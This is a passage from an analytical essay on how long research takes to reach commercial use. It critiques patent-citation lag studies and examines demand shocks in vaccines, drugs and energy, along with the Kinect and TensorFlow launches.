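Cao and colleagues also leave the endpoint of the lag unclear, describing it as the patent's issue date in one sentence and its filing date in another. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) cites a figure of 24 to 30 months for the typical time from filing to grant. If Cao and colleagues used the issue date, the average lag from paper to filing would be closer to eight years.

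Part of the increase since 1989 arises because the data include only papers from 1980 onward. A patent from 1989 could cite papers at most nine years old, while one from 2014 could cite papers up to 34 years old. Cao and colleagues also looked at only the newest paper each patent cited, and its age rose from less than five years to around ten by 2011. This is only slightly better evidence of a real slowdown, because the average patent in their data cites just 2.3 of these papers, so the newest is often chosen from only one or two.

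Patents are a particularly incomplete record of how industry uses machine-learning research. A company can download a method and run it on its own servers without patenting anything. Cao and colleagues found that patents had cited 25 percent of papers from the main computer-vision conferences, 11 percent from the main language-processing conferences, and 5 percent from two large general AI conferences.

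Septiandri and colleagues therefore looked at code as well. They studied 1,747 papers published between 2015 and 2022 on responsible AI, which covers subjects such as fairness, privacy and explainability. They measured how long it took for each paper to be first cited in an American patent and for its code to attract attention on GitHub, a website where programmers share software.

To deal with right-censoring, they used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics. Suppose 10 out of 100 papers reach a patent in their first year, and another 30 are too recent to follow any further, which leaves 60. If 6 of these reach a patent in the second year, the estimated share that has not reached a patent after two years is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Simply subtracting the 16 papers that reached a patent from the original 100 would give 84 percent, because it treats the 30 recent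 papers as if they had been followed for the full two years. The method assumes that recent papers will reach patents at about the same rate as older ones, which may not be true if a commercial shock has happened in between.

Septiandri and colleagues report that papers took an average of more than eight years to reach patents and one year to reach code. The patent figure is weak because only 97 of the papers, or about 6 percent, had reached a patent, and no paper was more than about eight years old when the data ended. The figure therefore mostly means that the wait was longer than the period studied.

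The figure for code is more reliable, since about 49 percent of the papers had a repository, but it measures something much less demanding. It measures the time until a GitHub user first starred the code, which is like bookmarking it, or made a copy. That user could be a student or a friend of the author. The sample also overrepresents papers with code, because Septiandri and colleagues drew some of the papers from a website that lists those with code. Even so, the result suggests that a firm can get a working version of many AI methods within about a year. If a firm takes much longer to start using one, the reason is more likely to be doubts about demand, the cost of running it at scale, or a lack of staff than difficulty reproducing the method.

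| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Last academic finding needed | First commercial introduction, 1975–85 | About 7 years |
| European Research Council | Publication of a funded paper | Filing of a patent that cites it | 3.7 years (or 3.1) |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Publication of a paper | Patent that cites it directly | About 6.7 years |
| Esposito | Publication of an NSF-funded paper | Filing of a patent, typically three citations away | 8 years |
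| WIPO | Publication of a scientific article | First patent citation | 10 years |
| Cao and colleagues | Publication of a paper on human-computer interaction | Any patent that cites it | 10.5 years |
| Septiandri and colleagues | Publication of a paper on responsible AI | First patent citation | More than 8 years |
| Septiandri and colleagues | Publication of a paper on responsible AI | First star or copy on GitHub | 1 year |

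Only Mansfield measured the time until a product, and the products he studied are more than 40 years old. None of the studies gives the time from a machine-learning paper to its first commercial use. The transformer took at most three years, but one famous success doesn't establish how long it usually takes.

### Why the age of cited papers can mislead

Cao and colleagues had a good reason to measure backwards from patents. An uncited paper may still be cited later, but a patent's reference list is complete when it is issued. The backward lag therefore avoids one problem of right-censoring, but it has two other problems that are serious when a field is changing quickly.

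One is that a faster take-up rate also brings old, unused ideas into use. In the simple model described earlier, doubling the take-up rate immediately halves the wait for a new idea. Three years later, however, the ideas that firms put to use are still 5.4 years old on average, compared with six before the shock. Of the 49.2 ideas waiting at that point, 26.5 date from before the shock and are nine years old on average, while the other 22.7 have an average age of only about 1.3 years, and firms draw on both groups at the same rate. Someone who measured only the backward lag would therefore conclude that the wait had fallen by a tenth rather than by half.

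The change appears much sooner in the forward lag, which also counts papers not yet used. Before the shock, firms use 28 percent of new papers within two years, compared with 49 percent of papers published just after it. A researcher could see this increase two years after the shock if the data include first uses and not just citations.

The other problem is growth in the number of papers. Suppose publications grow at a continuous rate of n a year and firms take up unused ideas at a rate of r. For every paper published today, there were only e^(−na) papers a years ago, and a share e^(−ra) of those is still unused. The ideas available at age a are therefore proportional to e^(−(r+n)a), and their average age when firms use them is

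1/(r + n)

If the number of papers published each year is constant, n is zero and the average age at use is 1/r, which is the true average wait. With r = 1/6, this is six years. If n is 0.32, publications double about every 26 months and the average age at use is only about two years, even though a new paper still takes six years on average to be used. Firms appear to use ideas quickly only because most existing ideas are new.

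So a field that starts publishing faster will appear to speed up its use of research even if firms behave exactly as before. It can also appear to slow down when growth in papers slows. If the growth rate n falls from 0.32 to 0.10 and stays there, the average age at use eventually rises from 2.1 years to 3.75, even though new papers wait just as long to be used. Because the number of AI papers has grown rapidly, the age of the papers behind recent AI products is weak evidence about the effect of ChatGPT.

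The results on human-computer interaction are harder to dismiss because the field was growing. Its largest conference, CHI, went from 74 papers in 1982 to 1,200 in 2018, or roughly 8 percent more each year. If the take-up rate had stayed constant, this growth should have kept the cited papers young. Their age rose anyway, which suggests that firms either were slower to use new work or kept going back to the same classic papers.

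### Counting papers and patents separately

Some researchers compare the number of papers and patents on a topic over time instead of using citations. Bin Ramli did this for AI in *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis*, a preprint dated September 2026, using 20,000 papers from 2016 to 2026 and 10,000 American patent records from 2016 to 2025. A language model converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program sorted the texts into eight topics. For each topic, Bin Ramli shifted the quarterly patent counts in time against the quarterly paper counts to find the delay at which the two matched best.

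In all eight topics, the best match put patents 2.5 to 8 years (10 to 32 quarters) before papers. For large language models the gap was 4.5 years. Taken literally, this would mean companies patented AI methods years before anyone published them. Companies do sometimes file first, because a publication can spoil a later patent application. The European Research Council found that only 22 percent of the patents reported by its researchers cited a paper from the same project, and it thinks this is because the teams patented before they published. But filing first would normally explain a gap of only months.

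The sampling is a better explanation. Recent patent applications are often still secret, which makes patents appear to peak earlier. The number of papers jumps in 2026, which Bin Ramli attributes to updates in the index, and this makes papers appear to peak later. The longest shifts also leave little data to compare. When patents are shifted by 32 quarters, only those from 2016 to 2018 line up with any papers, so the match depends on about 11 quarters of data. Bin Ramli describes the offsets as a feature of this sample, and they should not count as evidence about the direction or length of the lag.

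Bin Ramli also tested whether growth in the number of papers helps predict growth in the training compute of the largest AI models. The test compared forecasts based on compute from the previous two quarters with forecasts that also used paper counts from those quarters. Adding paper counts brought no statistically significant improvement in any of the eight topics. The p-values, which give the probability of a pattern at least this strong if paper counts had no predictive value, ranged from 0.14 to 0.81, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

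This fits the idea that money and chips limit the size of models more than a shortage of published ideas does. But the test used about ten years of quarterly data and could detect only effects that arrive within half a year. If a paper usually takes three years to influence a large training run, the test would miss that influence.

### Spread between countries

The adoption lags in WIPO's 2026 report measure a later part of the process, from the invention of a technology to its first use in each country. The telegraph and the car took around four decades to spread around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo written for the report, uses data on 31 technologies in 139 countries to estimate that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for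 those from after 2000.

Some of that fall may occur because a technology invented after 2000 has not existed long enough to show a lag of 50 years. The acceleration is probably still real, because a service that runs over the internet does not need new wires or roads in each country. But it is not evidence that firms turn papers into products faster. By WIPO's measure, ChatGPT had almost no lag, even though the paper that introduced the transformer was more than five years old when ChatGPT came out.

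The WIPO report also gives a figure that more closely measures the lag from paper to product. Genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval, partly because breeders have to adapt them to local soil, climate and pests. Even very high demand would not remove all of that delay, or all of the delay for drugs and vaccines that need clinical trials.

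## What happened when markets for medicines and energy technology suddenly grew?

When a government starts paying for a vaccine, or an oil embargo raises the price of fuel, firms can suddenly earn more from certain technologies even though the technologies have not improved. This makes medicine and energy better than AI for testing whether demand leads firms to take up unused ideas. In medicine, researchers can also count projects at each stage, from patents and animal tests to trials in people.

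### Vaccines on the shelf

In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein (2004) studied three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government created a fund to compensate people harmed by certain childhood vaccines, which protected the manufacturers from lawsuits. The fund covered vaccines against polio, whooping cough, diphtheria, tetanus, measles, mumps and rubella. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began to pay the full cost of flu shots. Officials wanted more people to take existing vaccines, and none of the policies came right after a new vaccine for the same disease.

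Finkelstein compared six diseases that the policies affected with 26 that they did not. She counted diphtheria and tetanus as one disease, and measles, mumps and rubella as another, because manufacturers almost always combine these vaccines. Between 1983–86 and 1996–99, new clinical trials (tests in people) rose from 0.46 to 2.04 a year for the average affected disease, and from 0.09 to 0.59 for the average comparison disease. The increase was therefore about 1.1 trials a year larger per affected disease. Finkelstein's main estimate, which uses every year of data, is 1.2, or roughly two and a half times the affected diseases' average of about 0.5 trials a year before the policies.

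In percentage terms, however, trials grew faster for the comparison diseases. If both groups would otherwise have grown by the same percentage, these averages would show no effect. But the comparison group includes every unaffected disease that had a trial at any time in the 17 years, which means many of them started from zero. Among the seven comparison diseases that already had trials before 1987, the average rose only from 0.32 to 0.57. Finkelstein reports that the finding also held in a statistical model that compares percentage changes.

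The extra trials began about a year after each policy, and people in the industry told Finkelstein that a trial takes six to eighteen months to set up. She then looked for a similar rise in earlier-stage research.

| Activity | Average per disease per year | Estimated change | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clinical trials | 0.48 | +1.21 | 0.85 to 1.57 |
| New animal tests | 0.46 | +0.12 | −0.22 to 0.45 |
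| Patents filed by companies | 0.27 | +0.20 | −0.05 to 0.44 |
| Patents filed by nonprofit bodies | 0.19 | +0.12 | −0.08 to 0.32 |

Human trials rose almost at once after the policies began, but Finkelstein found no clear rise in patents or animal tests, even when she allowed for delays of up to ten years. If the policies had worked by encouraging new science, patents and animal tests should have risen first and human trials some years later. The first new trials must therefore have tested vaccines that firms had already developed and set aside. People in the industry confirmed that firms routinely shelve vaccines after animal tests if they don't look profitable. Nearly all of the extra trials in the first three years came from firms that already sold a vaccine, which were the most likely to have shelved candidates.

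The evidence that firms used shelved candidates is stronger than the evidence that the policies produced no new science. An increase of 0.2 company patents a year is small next to 1.2 trials but large compared with the average of 0.27, and the true increase could be twice as big. Finkelstein's data on animal tests were also much poorer than her data on human trials, and inventors patent only a small share of basic vaccine research.

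The extra trials had not faded by 1999. A permanently larger market can cause a lasting increase even if laboratories produce nothing extra, because firms test more of the candidates that laboratories finish each year. Suppose laboratories finish ten candidates a year, and firms test two and shelve eight. If the larger market makes five of the ten worth testing, firms will run five trials a year from then on, plus a temporary burst of trials of candidates shelved earlier. In the simple stock model, the whole increase would be temporary, because firms would only be using up a fixed stock faster.

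The policies shortened the wait for trials to begin but did not shorten the trials themselves. Approvals of new vaccines did not rise in a policy's first six years, and after that they rose by 0.3 to 0.4 a year for each affected disease. This delay fits the usual seven to eight years between the start of a vaccine trial and approval.

Not every shelved project used an idea for the first time, either. Between a third and two fifths of the extra trials tested a vaccine against a single disease, which Finkelstein considers the bigger technical step because the technology is new for that disease. The others combined vaccines against several diseases. Some projects also offered patients little benefit. The existing hepatitis B vaccine was already about 95 percent effective, so Finkelstein concludes that new versions would mostly have taken sales from it. Flu vaccines had more room to improve.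 The first nasal flu vaccine, approved in 2003, was 85 percent effective in healthy adults, compared with at most 58 percent for the vaccines available in 1993. Finkelstein credits the 1993 policy with this vaccine, but only by extending her estimates beyond the years in her data.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

Covid-19 produced a far larger shock, which also shortened the trials. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. In March a volunteer received the first dose of a vaccine from Moderna, an American company, and regulators authorized the vaccine in December. It was an mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus. The American government paid for much of its development. In July the government also agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech 1.95 billion dollars for 100 million doses of their mRNA vaccine if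 regulators authorized it. Public money and certain demand let companies overlap the stages of testing and manufacture doses before they had results.

The lag between research and use depends on which finding you count from. In 2005, 15 years before the vaccines, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to stop mRNA from provoking a harmful immune reaction. But both vaccines also used a method, published in 2017, for holding a coronavirus protein in the right shape. Mansfield's rule of counting from the last finding needed would give a lag of about three years.

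Moderna had already tested mRNA vaccines for other diseases in people, so the pandemic mostly sped up a technology in late development rather than reviving a forgotten one. Money was only part of the change, because regulators also gave the vaccines priority and infections were so common that trials could quickly show whether a vaccine worked. There was no similar disease that got the same attention but no money, so nobody can say how much government funding sped up development.

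### A larger market for drugs

When a large generation reaches the age at which people take a certain kind of ordinary drug, the market for that drug grows for reasons unrelated to science. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used such changes in the United States to estimate that a 1 percent larger market leads to about 5 percent more new drugs, not counting generics (copies of drugs whose patents have expired). That figure comes from a draft of the paper. The published abstract reports a large effect on new molecular entities as well, which are drugs with an active ingredient that regulators have not approved before.

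An effect of this size is hard to explain by profit alone. If a market grows by 1 percent and the number of new drugs by 5 percent, expected revenue per new drug falls by roughly 4 percent, which should discourage some firms from developing one. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker response of about 0.25 percent more new drugs for each 1 percent increase in market size. They looked at worldwide demand and counted only new chemical entities, which may explain part of the gap. Both studies found that larger markets bring more drugs, but their estimates differ so much that the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

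Neither result provides much evidence about shelved ideas, because firms can predict population ageing decades ahead and have time to do new research before the customers arrive. Medicare Part D, which extended Medicare to prescription drugs, was more sudden. Congress passed it in 2003, and coverage began in 2006.

Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla (2020), in *Expected Profits and The Scientific Novelty of Innovation*, examined how new the science was in the trials that followed. They classified each drug by its approach, meaning its biological target and what it does to that target, such as blocking a particular enzyme. They counted how often firms had tried the same approach before in the same phase of trials. A drug with an untried approach scores one, and the scores they give as examples fit the formula 1/(1 + n), where n is the average number of earlier tries across the drug's approaches.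 The hepatitis C drug Harvoni combines two approaches, one tried three times before and the other twice, so n is 2.5 and its score is 0.29.

To isolate the effect of Part D, Dranove and colleagues compared diseases whose patients are mostly on Medicare with diseases of younger people. They estimate that from 2012 to 2018, Part D raised the number of trials by 106 percent for drugs with the most familiar approaches but by only 14 percent for drugs with untried ones. Trials of drugs with familiar approaches began to rise fairly soon after the law and levelled off in 2009, which suggested to them that firms had pulled some of these drugs "off the shelf". Trials of drugs with untried approaches did not increase until 2015.

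The 14 percent figure is more relevant to the question of lag, because a drug with an untried approach comes closer to being the first use of a published idea. A firm that develops the tenth drug to block the same enzyme may be using a candidate it had shelved, but the idea of blocking that enzyme was already in use. The burst after Part D therefore consisted mostly of additional products built on ideas that firms had already used.

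Firms also combined familiar approaches in new ways. Harvoni was the first drug to pair its two approaches, so it counts as completely novel on this second measure. But trials of the most novel combinations also rose by just 14 percent, compared with 84 percent for the least novel. In an earlier paper, *Pharmaceutical Profits and the Social Value of Innovation* (2014), Dranove and colleagues found that most of the response to Part D went to diseases that already had several treatments.

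Basic research responded even less. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, found no effect of Part D on scientific research in the following decade. Finkelstein similarly found that a larger market for vaccines led to more trials but no clear increase in the work that precedes them.

### More customers and more cash

Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, studied the same law and seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that firms that gained cash from Part D developed more novel drugs, and found no evidence of an increase in close copies of existing ones.

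For each new molecule, they calculated what share of its chemical building blocks it had in common with each earlier drug candidate, and called it novel if even its closest match was not very similar. Zocor and Mevacor, two drugs that lower cholesterol, share 82 percent of their structure, so whichever came second did not count as novel. More than 15 percent of new candidates shared over 80 percent of their structure with an earlier one.

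Molecules that were one standard deviation more novel had a 24 percent lower chance of approval, but their patents were worth about 10 percent more. A firm might therefore avoid novel molecules even when they are the better investment on average, because a failure could leave it short of money, and raising more from outside investors is expensive.

Krieger and colleagues separated the effect of cash from the effect of new customers by comparing how long the patents on firms' existing drugs had left. Suppose two firms each sell one drug for older people and one for children, with similar sales. At the first firm, the patent on the drug for older people has ten years left and the patent on the children's drug has two. At the second firm, the reverse is true. The first firm can expect ten years of extra sales from Part D, and the second only two. Both have the same opportunity to develop new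 drugs for older people, but the first can expect much more cash from the drugs it already sells.

When such a windfall led a firm to expand its research by 10 percent, it developed about 10 to 16 percent more novel drug candidates and at most 3 percent more close copies. The increase was strong in listed firms that had held little cash, while firms with large cash reserves did not respond. The new candidates were also for patients of all ages, including infants. If firms had only been trying to reach the new Medicare customers, they would have concentrated on drugs for the elderly.

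A new molecule can act on a target that researchers have known for decades, so a chemically novel drug is not necessarily scientifically novel. But this does not seem to explain why Krieger and colleagues disagree with Dranove and colleagues, because the Krieger team got similar results when it counted drugs with new biological targets instead.

The two results can both be true because the studies compare different things. Suppose firms start 100 trials of familiar drugs and 20 of novel ones each year for diseases of old age, and the same numbers for other diseases. Part D brings new customers, which leads firms to add 100 familiar trials for diseases of old age. It also brings cash, which firms spend on 10 more novel trials in each group. Comparing the two groups of diseases, as Dranove and colleagues did, would show 100 extra familiar trials and no extra novel ones, because both groups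 gained 10 novel trials. Comparing firms that got more cash with firms that got less, as Krieger and colleagues did, would show the extra novel trials but not the extra familiar ones, because all the firms compared gained the same new customers.

The two studies' findings may also differ because Krieger and colleagues count a drug candidate when it enters development, while Dranove and colleagues count it when it enters a trial. Novel candidates that firms started because of Part D would have taken years to reach trials, which could be why Dranove and colleagues saw no increase in untried approaches until 2015.

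More customers therefore seem to encourage firms to test new versions of proven drugs, while more money seems to let them try untested ideas. This agrees with evidence that venture capitalists back riskier start-ups when money is plentiful. The novel drugs may also matter more for later progress. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs.

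### Energy prices and patents

The oil crises of the 1970s made saving energy, and producing it without oil, suddenly more valuable. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States, and energy prices rose for most of the following eight years. Of the solar energy patents eventually granted to American inventors, 10 were applied for in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. The embargo covered less than three months of 1973, so it may not explain that year's increase, but it very probably explains most of the later ones.

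Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how patenting responded to energy prices. His later summary, *Lessons From Patents* (2003), gives the main estimate for 11 energy technologies, which is that a 1 percent increase in energy prices eventually raises patenting by 0.354 percent. Doubling prices would therefore raise patenting by about 28 percent. The growth in solar patents was clearly exceptional.

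Popp assumes that inventors judge future prices from past ones and give each earlier year 0.829 times the weight of the year after it. If prices rise and stay high, 17 percent of the effect on patenting comes in the first year (1 − 0.829), half within about 3.7 years, and 61 percent within five years (1 − 0.829⁵). This is quick for research, but the smooth pattern comes partly from the assumption. Inventors also have good reason to apply early because a patent's protection dates from the application, so a fast rise in patents does not necessarily mean that products arrived just as fast.

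Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. The stock model predicts this pattern when firms draw on a store of unused ideas. Popp suggested a similar explanation in a 1999 draft of his paper. Patenting of technologies for supplying energy, such as solar power, responded to prices in the same year, while patenting of methods for saving energy in existing processes responded more slowly. He thought that the know-how for many of the supply technologies had existed before the crisis, and that firms began using some of it once energy prices made the technologies worth selling.

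The regressions in the draft are not strong evidence for this. A 1 percent rise in the current price had an estimated effect of 1.08 percent for supply technologies and 0.80 percent for energy-saving technologies, but only 0.125 percent for the two together. The combined estimate is far below both separate estimates, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how Popp set up the calculation.

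Patents are also an awkward measure of old ideas coming into use, because they have to claim something new. The solar patents could have covered inventions that companies had kept secret, or the extra steps needed to make a published idea work, but not products that companies built from published designs.

Popp's main explanation for the early peak is that energy research became less productive. He measured the knowledge available to inventors as a stock of earlier patents, giving more weight to those that later patents were more likely to cite. Inventors patented more when this stock was more useful. But the chance that later inventors would cite a new energy patent fell over time, which suggests that each round of inventions left less to build on. When Popp replaced the knowledge stock with a steady time trend, higher prices appeared to *reduce* energy patenting, because the trend could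 not account for research being least productive just when prices had drawn the most people into it.

Popp's knowledge stock consists of already patented inventions. It grows with every new patent, although later additions may be worth less, whereas slack shrinks as firms use it. His results therefore show that inventors respond more strongly to demand when they have good earlier work to build on. They do not show how many published ideas were unused in 1973, or whether firms had used them up by 1980.

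There is also some evidence from products. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied the efficiency of new models of appliances such as air conditioners and gas water heaters over two decades. They associate a quarter to a half of the improvement with the rise in energy prices after 1973. A sizeable part of the rest would have happened without the price rise. Their estimates include both old and new ideas, so they show that prices changed what firms sold, but they don't show how long the ideas behind those products had gone unused.

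More recent evidence suggests that people with experience respond first. Dugoua and Gerarden found in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* that when natural gas prices rise, most of the extra patents in clean electricity come from inventors who already worked on it. Established vaccine firms likewise responded quickly to the vaccine policies, while other firms responded more slowly. In both cases, a sudden increase in demand seems to have had the most effect where somebody already had the skills, and perhaps a half-finished project.

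### Why clean-energy patents cite older papers

Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020), in *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, measured the average time from the publication of a paper to the application for an energy patent that cites it. For clean energy, they found the opposite of what we might expect if higher demand, driven by the oil crises and later concern about climate change, had shortened this wait.

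| Date of patent application | Clean energy | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–89 | 4.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 1990s | 5.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 2000s | 6.8 years | 9.1 years |
| 2010s | 8.4 years | 11.4 years |

One possible explanation is that inventors were working through a backlog of old papers. High energy prices or subsidies could have made long-neglected papers worth using, which would raise the average age of the papers used for a while. Inventors could also have used the easiest papers first, leaving those that take longer to turn into something practical. Faster use of all papers would not explain the pattern, because it gradually lowers the average age.

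The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that sudden demand led inventors to use neglected papers. If it had, the average age of cited papers should have risen when demand jumped and fallen again as the neglected papers were used up. Instead, the clean-energy lag rose in every period, including the 1990s, when energy was cheap. It was shortest in 1970–89, which includes the burst of patents after the oil embargo, even though a burst that relied mainly on old published science should have cited unusually old papers. This is weak evidence because only 245 clean-energy patents from those two decades cite a paper in the data, and the average does not separate the crisis years from the rest.

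The fossil-fuel patents are stronger evidence against the idea. Their lag rose by 6.0 years, compared with 3.6 for clean-energy patents. If subsidies and concern about the climate had led inventors to use up a stock of clean-energy papers, the lag should have risen more for clean energy. This comparison isn't perfect either, since high oil prices also reward better ways of using coal and gas, and inventors may have used up the easiest papers in both fields.

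A cause that affects both fields seems more likely. Computer searches have made older papers easier to find, and among patents that cite any papers, the average number cited rose from 3.1 to 7.5 for clean energy and from 2.3 to 6.1 for fossil fuels. Perrons and colleagues count each citation equally, so patents with long reference lists have the most influence on the average lag. If the extra citations are mostly to older background work, the measured lag would rise even if inventors were using new findings as quickly as before. The figures are also backward lags, which makes them poor evidence that clean-energy firms became slower to use new science. They give little support to the idea that an old stock was running out.

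## What did the Kinect and TensorFlow launches change?

The vaccine policies and Medicare Part D raised what firms could earn from a product. A launch can also give people a tool that lowers the cost of trying ideas. Economists have studied two such launches in computing, Microsoft's Kinect in November 2010 and Google's TensorFlow in November 2015. For Kinect, they examined what researchers published afterwards, and for TensorFlow, the market value of companies whose employees had AI skills.

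### A games sensor in the laboratory

Kinect was an add-on for the Xbox 360 games console that let people play by moving their bodies instead of holding a controller. It combined a colour camera, a depth sensor and several microphones with software that followed the players in three dimensions. Microsoft sold more than 8 million in two months.

Before Kinect, researchers in motion sensing, who try to get computers to follow moving people and objects, had much worse equipment. Some used ordinary cameras and wrote software to work out depth from flat images. Others used early 3D cameras, which cost 10,000 to 20,000 dollars, had low resolution and worked poorly when the lighting changed. Both groups had to write a lot of code before they could use the data. Kinect cost 150 dollars and made much of that code unnecessary.

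At first Kinect worked only with an Xbox. On launch day Adafruit Industries, a maker of electronics kits, offered $1,000 for the first free driver, a program that would let other machines read Kinect's data. Microsoft threatened to work with law enforcement, and Adafruit doubled the prize. A Spanish student, Héctor Martín, won it a week after the launch with a Kinect he had bought that morning. Microsoft soon gave up its objections. Neither Microsoft nor researchers had expected Kinect to become usable with other machines, so researchers could not have changed their plans in advance, which makes the launch a good natural experiment.

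In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) compared publications from 2007–10 with those from 2011–14, using the database of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. They studied 12,549 researchers who had published on motion sensing before Kinect and 9,590 who first did so afterwards. They compared each group with other researchers who had similar earlier output, numbers of coauthors and ranges of subjects.

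Furman and Teodoridis identified what researchers worked on with a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to appear together and treats each set as a topic, without anyone specifying the topics in advance. The model found roughly 50 topics across computer science and electrical engineering, and estimated how strongly each paper's abstract belonged to each one. Furman and Teodoridis then counted the topics in a researcher's papers each year and measured how far those topics were from the previous year's.

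| Yearly outcome, relative to similar researchers | Already in motion sensing | New to motion sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | +9% | +65% |
| Topics, counted again for each paper | +8% | +65% |
| Different topics | +5% | +43% |
| Distance from last year's topics | +7% | +66% |
| New coauthors | +5% | +59% |

The figures for newcomers are probably much too high, because Furman and Teodoridis identified newcomers by what they published after the launch. People who write more papers have more chances to write one on motion sensing. Suppose Kinect had no effect, and that after 2010 half of all researchers wrote two papers each and the other half wrote eight. If each paper had a 5 percent chance of being about motion sensing, researchers with at least one such paper would have written about 46 percent more papers on average than the rest. Matching researchers on their output before 2010 doesn't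 remove this problem, because it comes from differences in output after 2010.

Furman and Teodoridis also found that newcomers wrote 36 percent more papers on subjects other than motion sensing, and took this as a sign that Kinect had helped all of their work. But in the same example, where Kinect has no effect, newcomers still write about 21 percent more papers on other subjects. The 9 percent figure for established researchers is a better guide, because they were classed as established by what they had published before the launch.

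The evidence that researchers changed direction is also weaker than it appears in the table. A researcher who writes more papers will usually cover more topics. Among established researchers, the averages work out to about 3.5 topics per paper before Kinect and 3.9 after, compared with about 3.4 and 3.9 for the comparison group. The distance measure has a similar problem. It adds up the distances to all of the current year's topics, so it tends to rise with the number of topics.

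The signs of a change in direction are stronger among authors who were new to the database. From 2007 to 2010, about 1 percent of new authors had a paper on motion sensing in their first year. The share rose to 1.3 percent in 2011 and 2.5 percent in 2014. In an earlier study, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis found that the fall in cost made teams less dependent on motion-sensing specialists and helped bring in specialists from other areas. For example, one researcher who had worked on sound waves began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants.

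Kinect was cheaper than the earlier cameras, needed less expert programming, and was famous. Furman and Teodoridis think the reduced need for expert work mattered most, but they can't fully separate it from the low price or the publicity. They found that both rich and less wealthy institutions were among those that gained the most highly cited papers, which is some evidence that price wasn't the main reason.

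### From product to research

Furman and Teodoridis measured how a product affected research, which doesn't tell us whether the lag from research to products changed. A 2012 paper on detecting seizures with Kinect may give firms a new idea, but it doesn't show that any firm has used an old one. Some of the papers probably applied old methods to new problems, but that isn't industrial use either.

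In the stock model, more papers mean a larger supply of ideas. Suppose the supply rises by 9 percent, from 12 usable ideas a year to about 13.1, and firms still take up one sixth of the unused stock each year. After two years, firms are using only about 0.3 more ideas a year than before, and the unused stock has grown by nearly two ideas. A launch that mainly helps researchers will therefore add to the unused stock at first. If papers that used Kinect took about ten years to reach patents, as papers on human-computer interaction usually do, most of the effect on patents would have come in the 2020s.

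Research also seems to have picked up after Meta let researchers download and adapt its language model LLaMA in February 2023. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared the GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of 4,800 programmers who had worked on popular projects outside AI. The researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 percent relative to the programmers', depending on the method and the period.

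The release came less than three months after ChatGPT, when language-model research was already growing quickly, and the researchers' activity had been rising faster than the programmers' before the release. Habibi therefore avoids a strong claim about cause. Researchers in both universities and companies became more active, but only those in universities clearly contributed more to public code. Like the Kinect study, Habibi's study measures how much work people did, not whether a company put an idea into a product.

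### Free software for neural networks

TensorFlow was more directly connected to the lag, because it made methods already in print easier to use. It is a library of ready-made code for building and training neural networks. Training means adjusting a network's numbers many times to reduce its errors, which requires knowing how the error changes with each number. In TensorFlow, the programmer describes the network as a series of steps such as additions and multiplications. The software then works out how each number affects the error and can divide the calculation among many processors.

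Before TensorFlow, Google had used a system called DistBelief since 2011. Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016) explain in *TensorFlow* that trying a new training method in DistBelief meant rewriting part of the system in C++, a language most of its users did not normally work in. Dean and Monga (2015) write in *TensorFlow*, the post that announced the launch, that DistBelief also depended so heavily on Google's own computers that sharing research code with outsiders was nearly impossible. Outsiders could read Google's papers, but they often had to rebuild the methods themselves.

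Google released TensorFlow for free, under a licence that let companies use it. The same code could run on a desktop computer during an experiment and on a phone in a finished product. Dean and Monga promised that Google's researchers would share TensorFlow versions of the ideas they published. In a second launch post, *TensorFlow*, Google said it hoped people would exchange ideas "through working code rather than just research papers".

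Free libraries such as Theano, Caffe and Torch existed before TensorFlow. Abadi and colleagues describe them as flexible tools for a single computer. A start-up with one good graphics card could therefore have tried many published methods before TensorFlow launched in November 2015. TensorFlow would have saved it some work but perhaps not much money. The launch probably mattered more to firms that wanted to train large models on many machines, or to turn an experiment into a reliable product.

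People quickly found new uses for TensorFlow. In *Celebrating TensorFlow's First Year*, Stone mentions a Japanese farmer who trained a model to sort cucumbers by size and shape, radiologists who looked for signs of Parkinson's disease in scans, and biologists who searched aerial-style photographs for sea cows.

A user like the farmer might never have built a neural network from a paper. But nobody recorded how old the methods behind these projects were, or whether their users would have managed with Caffe instead.

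### What were investors paying for?

Rock (2022), in *Engineering value*, asked whether TensorFlow made other companies more valuable. He used more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from LinkedIn. He measured each listed company's exposure to TensorFlow by counting the AI skills on its employees' profiles in each quarter from 2014 to 2017. A company that employs AI specialists probably also has the data, computers and ways of working that they need, which are much harder to observe.

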